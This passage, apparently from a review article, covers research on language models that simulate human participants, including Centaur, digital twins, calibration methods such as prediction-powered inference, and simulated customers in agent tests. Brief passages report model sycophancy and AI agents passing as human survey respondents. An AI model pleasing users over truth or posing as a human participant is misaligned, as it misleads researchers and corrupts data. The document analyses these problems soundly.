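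Centaur's developers did not respond when Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's criticism for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that four tasks can't refute the whole approach but do "shift the burden of proof". The developers later tested Centaur on new tasks from a larger collection, Psych-201, and found that fine-tuning had improved its predictions by 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10 (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*). Habits specific to the training experiments would not have helped on these new tasks, but general ones, such as repeating the last choice, might have.

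Another objection is that Centaur doesn't explain anything. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. The objection matters to psychologists who want a theory of the mind, but a researcher who only needs simulated participants can accept a model that nobody understands, provided its behaviour is right.

### More participants or more experiments?

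A small model can learn familiar experiments almost as well as a large one. Before fine-tuning, Oh and Gobet's smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, typically gave the choice a person made a probability of 48 percent. Fine-tuning raised this to 59 percent, the same as their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. (These are geometric means, calculated from the average penalty.)

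On 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, the eight models scored between 36 and 45 percent, and the larger models in each family did better. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters and no training on human choices scored 42 percent. Only three of the fourteen models that Oh and Gobet trained beat it on these experiments, though all fourteen had beaten it on the familiar ones.

Each doubling of the number of training participants helped less than the one before, so Oh and Gobet suspect that a wider range of experiments would help more than additional people doing the same ones. They didn't test this, because every training set they used included all 160 experiments. Improvement on SocSci210 followed a similar pattern, levelling off after about 10 percent of the participants.

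### Realistic variety, wrong people

Fine-tuning has worked worst for digital twins. Ahn and colleagues compared two twin models before and after fine-tuning on human answers. Peng and colleagues had trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers and tested it on the 19 new studies. Toubia and colleagues had lightly trained GPT-4.1-mini on 500 personas from Twin-2K-500.

| | GPT-4.1 before | GPT-4.1 after | GPT-4.1-mini before | GPT-4.1-mini after |
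|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-specific differences recovered, in percentage points of variance | 4.31 | 1.71 | 5.67 | 0.52 |
| Correlation between simulated and human item means | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Average error in item means, out of 100 | 8.6 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 11.8 |

The first row concerns differences such as Carla's unusually strong feelings about Main Street. The share of these that GPT-4.1-mini recovered fell from a tenth to about a hundredth. Meanwhile, the spread of GPT-4.1's answers to a typical question rose from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread.

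Both changes can happen at once because the spread doesn't depend on who gives which answer. Suppose Carla, Marcus and Priya rate a proposal at 20, 50 and 80. A model that predicts 45, 50 and 55 puts them in the right order but makes them too alike. If fine-tuning changes the predictions to 50, 80 and 20, the average and the spread are right, but every rating belongs to the wrong person. The average error per person rises from about 17 points to 40.

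Ahn and colleagues used GPT-4.1's answers at a temperature of zero, so random draws can't explain much of their extra variety. The fine-tuned model must have responded more strongly to differences between the personas, but in ways that didn't match how those people differed on the new questions. It may have learned connections that held only in the earlier survey.

The SocSci210 models gave similar results. After training on people's answers, the Qwen model explained 7.57 percent of the variance in people's deviations from the item mean in the 170 training studies, but only 0.73 percent in the 40 new ones. The version trained on pairs of answers explained 3.65 percent in the training studies and 1.83 percent in the new ones. GPT-4o-mini, which had trained on none of these studies, explained 1.50 and 1.77 percent. In the new studies, then, the first model was worse than GPT-4o-mini at telling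 people apart, even though training had brought it much closer to the distribution of human answers.

Better training might still help models simulate individuals. The GPT-4.1-mini model had very little training for this, and most data sets don't show how the same person behaves in different experiments. In Psych-101 and Psych-201, no individual appears in more than one experiment. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) describes a model trained to predict a person's behaviour in one task from their choices in another.

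### Do better models simulate people better?

Larger models usually do, but the effect of post-training depends on what the researcher asks for. In SimBench, where post-trained models forecast a group's answers instead of playing its members, Hu and colleagues used a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than spreading the answers evenly. In simplified form, the score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{distance from model to people}}{\text{distance from even spread to people}}\right)$$

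The distance is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If people split 70 to 30 and the model's distribution is 80 to 20, the model is 10 points away and an even spread is 20 points away, so the score is 50.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had the highest score at 40.8. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Scores rose steadily each time model size multiplied, but extra reasoning before the answer didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.5 when it could reason at length.

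Psych-201, the larger 2026 collection, instead tests how much probability a model gives to each choice a real person made. It covers 208,021 people and nearly 26 million responses. By this measure, post-training made models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families worse in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues found average declines of 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. The declines were largest in experiments on language and reasoning.

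Newer base models predicted people better than older ones, but post-training worsened the newer models' predictions more. For instruction-following models, the loss was 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Overconfidence can't be the only cause, because the models' most likely answer was also right less often after post-training, which wouldn't happen if they had only become surer of the same answers.

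Adding a participant's age, nationality, education and other details made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. This held even in developmental studies, where people of different ages are known to behave differently.

SimBench scores also rose with general ability, and their correlation with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, was 0.94. The models ranged from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, so size may account for much of the variation in both scores. The link seems to weaken among stronger models, at least on other tasks. In Wu and colleagues' later tests of everyday reasoning, the far more capable GPT-5.2 matched people's average answers no better than GPT-4o did.

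## When can simulated answers count as evidence about people?

Fine-tuning has made simulated answers more realistic but not reliable, so researchers still need a way to use imperfect simulators. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) compares two approaches. In heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated answers resemble human ones where both exist, then rely on simulated answers alone in a similar setting. In statistical calibration, they also collect some human answers in the new setting and use them to measure and remove the simulation's error. Hullman and colleagues accept heuristic validation for exploratory research, which looks for ideas worth testing. They recommend calibration for confirmatory research, which tests whether an effect exists and estimates its size.

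### Why a close match isn't enough

A small error can ruin a result if it is related to the thing under study. If a model slightly overestimates what one party's supporters give to charity and underestimates what the other's give, the overall average can be right while the simulation shows a gap between the parties that doesn't exist.

Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model predicted yes-or-no labels with 90 percent accuracy. When a regression used those labels in place of human ones, its estimate was off by roughly 30 percent. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

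Simulated answers can safely replace human ones only if two things are both true: the model did not train on the kind of scenario under study, and its errors do not change the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who could be confident of the second condition would no longer need the simulation.

Checking known cases does give a guarantee if the researcher defines a family of scenarios in advance and tests a random sample of it. Manning and Horton did this with their 883,320 invented games. The model's accuracy on the sampled games is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole family, even if it had memorised some of them. But the guarantee doesn't cover real situations outside the family, and most researchers want to draw conclusions about those.

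Generating more answers doesn't help either, because a larger simulated sample only makes it easier to detect effects in the simulation. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) correctly proves that a larger sample has a better chance of detecting a real effect, and presents cheap simulated answers as a way to enlarge the sample. But suppose a leaflet has no effect on people and a 2-point effect in the simulation, and that answers have a standard deviation of 50 points. With 100 simulated participants per group, the standard error of the difference is 7 points, so the researcher would usually miss the false effect. With 100,000 per group, it is 0.22 points, and the researcher is almost certain to report an effect that doesn't exist in people.

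### Promising method or fallacy?

Anthis and colleagues think simulation is worth developing because its main problems look solvable. They list five: too little variety, bias about particular groups, sycophancy (a tendency to please the user), mechanisms unlike human ones, and poor performance in unfamiliar settings. As a possible example of sycophancy, they mention that GPT-4 trusts other players more than people do, and becomes more trusting when told to be. They argue that most studies have used only a small fraction of the available remedies. One remedy they suggest is building personas from messages and posts that people wrote for other purposes, since people may present themselves too favourably in interviews.

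Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, rejects the idea of replacing participants and lists six fallacies behind it:

1. Treating the prediction of words as human intelligence.
2. Assuming that a model answers like the average person.
3. Taking a match between results as an explanation of human behaviour.
4. Attributing a mind to the model.
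5. Treating identities such as "Black woman" as fixed and uniform.
6. Using model output as a primary source of evidence about the human mind.

Lin's argument against the sixth is the most important for researchers. They can't assume that a model answers as a given group would, so they have to collect human data to find out, even though they turned to simulation to avoid collecting it.

This is a good argument against replacing all human participants, but not against replacing some of them. If 500 people and a simulation give as precise an answer as 1,000 people, the researcher has saved money and still has human data. Lin also accepts simulation as a supplement, and Anthis and colleagues recommend it for pilot studies, so they disagree mostly about how much the method could eventually do.

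The fallacies about minds matter less once human data are available. Calibration against those data gives an unbiased result no matter how the simulated answers are produced, even by rolling dice. How the model produces its answers still matters when a researcher relies on a simulation in a setting where nobody has asked any people.

Lin may be right that bare identity labels are a problem, but may be wrong to suggest replacing them with a context, such as a young entrepreneur from Atlanta who cares about sustainable fashion. Although such details can make the answers more varied, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that detailed invented profiles predicted customers' behaviour worse than age and gender alone.

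In *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, Crockett and Messeri warn that simulated participants could entrench narrow research practices while making the findings seem more general than they are, even though supporters hope simulations will let psychologists study more kinds of people. In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, Crockett (2026) adds that researchers may drift towards questions that suit automated tools and the companies that fund the work. Companies also change their models without notice, which makes results hard to repeat. Crockett recommends open models with documented training data, and continued support for interviews and fieldwork.

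Statistical correction can't answer this objection, because even when an estimate is unbiased, researchers may have chosen the question only because a model could handle it. So far, though, the objection is a prediction about how researchers will behave. Hullman and colleagues share the concern and say that cheap online participants may already have narrowed research towards questions that fit in a survey. The reply *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability* calls the critique "correct but incomplete", because the critique doesn't distinguish models that replace participants from models that help researchers reach more diverse participants.

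### Correcting a simulation with real answers

The best-known method of calibration is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose a council wants to know what share of residents support closing Main Street. It surveys 200 residents chosen at random and has background details for 10,000 others. The calculation has three steps:

1. Simulate the 10,000 residents whom nobody surveyed and average their answers. Suppose simulated support is 62 percent.
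2. Simulate the 200 surveyed residents too, and compare them with their real answers. Suppose real support is 54 percent and simulated support is 60 percent, so the average error is −6 points.
3. Add the error to the large simulated average: 62 − 6 = 56 percent.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, write this as

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde{f}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)$$

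where $Y_i$ is a surveyed person's real answer, $f_i$ is the same person's simulated answer, and $\tilde{f}_j$ is the simulated answer of somebody nobody surveyed. Here $n$ is 200 and $N$ is 10,000.

A constant error in the simulation cancels out. If the model had made every answer 20 points more favourable, the simulated averages would be 82 and 80, the average error would be −26, and the result would still be 56.

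The survey alone gives 54 percent. The extra 2 points come from the simulation, in which support is 2 points lower among the surveyed residents than among the others. That suggests the survey happened to include slightly too many people of the kind who oppose the closure. The simulation can detect this kind of chance imbalance only if it can distinguish supporters from opponents.

The correction makes the estimate worse if the simulation can't predict well enough how people's answers differ. When the number of simulated answers, $N$, is very large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from how much the simulation's errors vary from person to person. If simulated and real answers both have variance $\sigma^2$, and their correlation across people is $r$, the errors have variance $2\sigma^2(1 - r)$. At $r = 0.2$ this is $1.6\sigma^2$, so 1,000 people plus a simulation give an estimate no more precise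 than 625 people without one.

### What is the simulation worth?

A later version of the method avoids this loss by giving the simulation a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n)$$

$\bar{Y}$ is the average real answer, and $\bar{f}_N$ and $\bar{f}_n$ are the average simulated answers for the unsurveyed and surveyed people. A weight of 1 gives the 56 percent above, and a weight of 0 leaves out the simulation and gives 54 percent. A weight of 0.4 gives 54 + 0.4 × 2 = 54.8 percent.

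To find the best weight, suppose simulated answers are unlimited, so that $\bar{f}_N$ has no sampling error. If real answers have standard deviation $\sigma_Y$ and simulated ones $\sigma_f$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda r \sigma_Y \sigma_f + \lambda^2 \sigma_f^2}{n}$$

This is smallest when $\lambda = r\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$, where it equals

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2\,(1 - r^2)}{n}$$

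An ordinary survey of $m$ people has a variance of $\sigma_Y^2/m$. Setting this equal to the variance from combining $n$ people with an unlimited simulation gives $m = n/(1 - r^2)$, the size of an equally precise ordinary survey.

| Correlation between real and simulated answers | What 1,000 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | about 1,040 |
| 0.5 | about 1,330 |
| 0.7 | about 1,960 |
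| 0.9 | about 5,260 |

In Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, digital twins' answers had an average correlation of about 0.2 with those of the people they simulated. At that correlation, an unlimited number of twins would add as much precision as surveying about 40 more people per 1,000. A poll of 1,000 people and 50,000 such twins should therefore report the precision of about 1,040 respondents, not 51,000.

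In an experiment, the researcher calculates a corrected average for each condition and subtracts one from the other. In Chen, Guo and Li's formula, the gain in precision depends on $r$, the correlation between real and simulated answers within each condition. A simulation could therefore predict the treatment effect perfectly and still add no precision. If it gives one answer for everybody who read the leaflet and another for everybody who didn't, its answers don't vary within either group, and $r$ is 0. Models' success at forecasting average effects can help researchers choose an experiment, but this method doesn't use it.

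David Broska, Michael Howes and Austin van Loon used this method to develop a way of planning studies, which they call the mixed subjects design. It calculates how many human participants would give the same precision as a combined sample, and how to divide a budget between human and simulated participants. Suppose a researcher has $5,000, a human answer costs $5 and a simulated one costs a cent. The budget buys either 1,000 human answers, or 900 human answers and 50,000 simulated ones, 900 of which simulate the people surveyed. If the correlation between human and simulated answers is 0.7, the mixed sample is as precise as a sample of about 1,735 people. At 0.35 the equivalent is about 1,020 people, and at 0.2 it is about 940, so the researcher would do better to spend the whole budget on people.

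Gains in practice have been small. Hullman and colleagues, including Broska, report that the mixed subjects design combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions, the number the formula gives for a correlation of about 0.35. Krsteski and colleagues applied prediction-powered inference to two large surveys with 100 human responses and gained up to 14 percent.

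*Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2025) reports somewhat better results with a related method for experiments. The method has several models predict how each real participant would answer in each condition, so it needs no additional profiles. It combines the predictions with an ordinary regression fitted to the experiment's own data, giving more weight to whatever reduces the uncertainty. In samples of 75 people, it matched the precision of the standard method with up to 20 percent fewer participants.

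Better models could increase these gains, but no simulation can predict the part of people's answers that changes from day to day. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human answers to measure the simulation's error would be just as satisfied with those answers alone. For a small study, the answer may often be yes. In a large medical trial, where each participant is expensive, needing even a tenth fewer participants could matter.

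### What the correction assumes

Prediction-powered inference doesn't assume that the simulation is accurate, but it does rest on other conditions:

- The people in the survey and the profiles used for the rest of the simulation come from the same population, or the researcher can reweight them to match. Personas that a model has made up don't meet this condition.
- Nobody trained or adjusted the model on the answers of the people in the survey. If somebody did, the measured error would be too small.
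- The same model, prompt and settings produce the simulated answers for both groups.
- The human sample is large enough to estimate the average error and the best weight.

The usual guarantees hold for large samples, but for randomised experiments, *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* derives estimates of the average treatment effect that are unbiased in samples of any size. Unbiased estimates are right on average over many repetitions, but the estimate from any single study can still be too high or too low.

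Any fault in the human data also carries over into the corrected figure. If only people with strong views return the council's questionnaire, the corrected figure describes people with strong views. A newer problem is that AI agents can now pass as human participants in online research, as Anders, Buder and colleagues (2026) warn in *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*. Suppose a fifth of the council's 200 respondents are such agents, and that they answer as the simulation does. Measured support rises from 54 to 55.2 percent. The correlation between the survey answers and the simulated ones also rises, so the contamination makes the simulation appear more accurate.

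### What would a mistake cost?

The evidence a researcher needs depends on what happens if the simulation is wrong. Mistakes matter least when the simulated answers don't have to be right. In *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) used simulated participants to find badly worded survey questions. Their program creates 50 personas, has a model reason through each question as each persona, and looks for differences in how the personas understood it. One survey asked how often people had encountered online content made with AI. A simulated participant who knew little about AI reasoned that it might not recognise such content, while one who knew a lot expected to spot it. The question therefore mixed up how much AI content people see with how much they notice, which is a flaw whether or not either persona resembles a real person.

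Hazra and colleagues compared the program with two alternatives on this survey. The program found 82 errors, while a language model that read the questions without simulating anybody found 34. Of the errors that raters considered important, the program found 49 that the model alone missed, but it missed 11 that the model caught. A pilot with six paid participants cost about as much as several runs of the program, and the raters gave the participants' comments much lower marks. However, the raters were four of the program's developers, and the comparison covered only one survey. The model working alone was also a slightly older version of Claude than the one the program used to review the questions.

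Twelve researchers then tried the program on their own studies. One was already running a survey about women's access to digital finance in Ethiopia, with a question about whether "the wife" could use her husband's phone. The program flagged that many of the women were widowed or had never married. Of the eleven researchers who rated the program, five said the review took longer than working alone, and four said it took less time. But a false alarm takes a researcher a few minutes to check, and a flaw that the program misses would have been in the study anyway.

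Errors matter more when researchers use a simulation to choose which treatments to test on people. Suppose a health agency uses one to screen 100 candidate messages, of which 10 work. According to Hullman and colleagues, Cui, Li and Zhou's simulations reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects in published experiments. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people. At those rates, the agency would select 8 of the messages that work and 75 of those that don't. Fewer than one in ten of the selected messages would work, which is no better than choosing at random.

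Ranking the messages by simulated effect and testing the top few should work better, because models inflate effects but often put them in roughly the right order. The ranking is least reliable when the effects are small. In automated experiments by Manning and colleagues, simulations got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller ones. In Cui, Li and Zhou's work, the share of main effects reproduced fell from 77 to 42 percent for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

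If a simulation ranks a message too high, researchers waste one human test but discover the mistake, whereas if it ranks a message too low, they never test it on people and don't learn that it would have worked. They can measure how often they miss effective messages this way by also testing a few low-ranked messages chosen at random. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish how they used simulations to choose their studies, along with the human results, so that others can judge how useful the rankings are.

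When simulated answers are published as an estimate of public opinion, no later test will catch a mistake. Pew's simulated Americans were off by an average of 12 points, and anyone who relied on such figures couldn't tell which ones were wrong. Researchers who publish these estimates need to compare them with answers from a human sample for the same questions and population, and to state how many people answered.

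### Speaking for people nobody asked

Supporters of simulation have proposed it for people who are hard to study, such as elites, small minorities and people who lived in the past. Correction works worst for these groups. Suppose a minority makes up 5 percent of the town, so about 10 of the council's 200 respondents belong to it. An estimate of the group's support based on their answers has a standard error of about 16 points. Adding simulated answers that have a correlation of 0.3 with the real ones lowers this only to about 15. If nobody in the group answered, the council can't measure the simulation's error for that group.

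A correction calculated from the whole sample can't be relied on for the minority. The simulation overstated support by 6 points in the whole sample, but it might understate the minority's support by 10. Pew's errors varied between groups in this way, and Wang and colleagues found that simulated members of some groups sounded more like outsiders imitating them than like actual members.

Part of the appeal of simulated people is avoiding the need for consent. *Using large language models to facilitate academic work in the psychological sciences* includes informed consent among the things that slow down research with people. There is no one to ask when a persona describes nobody in particular, but a digital twin is based on a real person's record. Suppose Carla agreed to answer a survey about shopping, but not to let a model later answer questions about her religion or health. She could refuse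 those questions in an interview, but her twin will answer them, and she may never find out. Its answers could harm her if somebody acts on them, whether or not they are right. Consent to build a twin should therefore state what others may ask it, who may use it and when they must delete it.

Even if each person consented, the twins wouldn't be their representatives. When residents answer a council's survey, they can complain that the question is unfair, raise a problem the council hadn't considered, or change their minds after talking to neighbours. They can also hold the council to what they said. A simulation might produce similar text, but no resident would have taken part in the decision. In the Ethiopian study, simulation served the women better by improving the questions they would answer themselves.

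### Simulated users in tests of AI systems

Developers also use simulated people to test AI systems. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, one language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return an order. The agent has to help while following company rules, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the right state. If the simulated customer behaves unrealistically, that error affects the agent's score.

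Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 language models. The models were too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at the start, show little real uncertainty, and adapt to the agent's mistakes instead of objecting. This made the tasks easier, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. The simulated customers also gave higher ratings afterwards than people did. GPT-5.1 overestimated the overall quality of the service by 18 percent of the scale.

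The table compares two of the models with how well separate groups of people agree with each other. The first two rows are scored from 0 to 100, and higher scores are more humanlike.

| | Between groups of people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |
| Similarity in style of communication | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Average gap in the agent's success rate | 8.1 points | 11.9 points | 9.6 points |

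DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest overall similarity. GPT-4o wrote much less like a person, but the agent's success rates with it were closer to its success rates with people. The gap was only slightly larger than the gap between two human groups. As Li and Ji found with treatment effects, realistic answers and accurate results don't necessarily go together. Four small models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour scored between 47 and 67 overall, below most of the general models in the comparison.

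The agent's score also depends on which model simulates the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0 percent of retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could mistake a difference that large for an improvement in the agent.

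They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The set had three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those where the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer to those where it had succeeded in all five. Its success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50 percent. With American participants it was 45.2 percent, but this average hides two larger differences.

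The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated score was almost exactly right for the first group and more than 10 points too high for the second. A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers wouldn't learn that the agent served some real customers worse.

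The difference between easy and hard tasks was larger for simulated customers than for people. People succeeded in 30.8 percent of attempts at tasks where simulated customers had always failed, and in 39.0 percent of attempts at tasks where simulated customers had succeeded 60 percent of the time. Chance probably explains part of the gap on the tasks where simulated customers always failed. If they had a 20 percent chance of completing a task, they would fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so they would probably have completed some of these tasks with more attempts.

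The people in both studies were also acting, since they followed instructions about what to buy or return. Comparisons with ordinary users gave similar results. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, used about 1,000 real conversations with chatbots and found that simulated users rarely reproduced the misunderstandings and other friction that real users cause. They warn that tests with simulated users may give overly optimistic results. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that simulated users of a search assistant wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Instructions to be brief and examples of real messages changed the length but didn't make the simulated users hard to tell from real ones. Changing the model's weights closed the gap and removed a bias in the evaluation that prompting had not.

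Simulated users must stick to their assigned role as well as behave realistically. A simulated customer who reveals a detail too early or ends the conversation before the problem is solved has changed the task, even if a real person might do the same. *UserProxyBench* (2026) therefore scores how well simulated users keep to their role, separately from the agent's performance. A simulated user could score well and still be far more patient than any real customer.

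Developers can correct these scores in the same way as a survey. They can run every task with simulated users, run a random selection with real ones, and adjust for the average difference. They need to do this for each agent, because the distortion may differ between agents. Suppose one agent succeeds 72 percent of the time with simulated users and 50 percent with real ones, while another succeeds 70 and 60 percent of the time. The simulation ranks the first agent higher because it never tests how either handles a vague or irritated customer. Some developers now also train agents on conversations with simulated users, which does little to teach the agents to deal with such customers.
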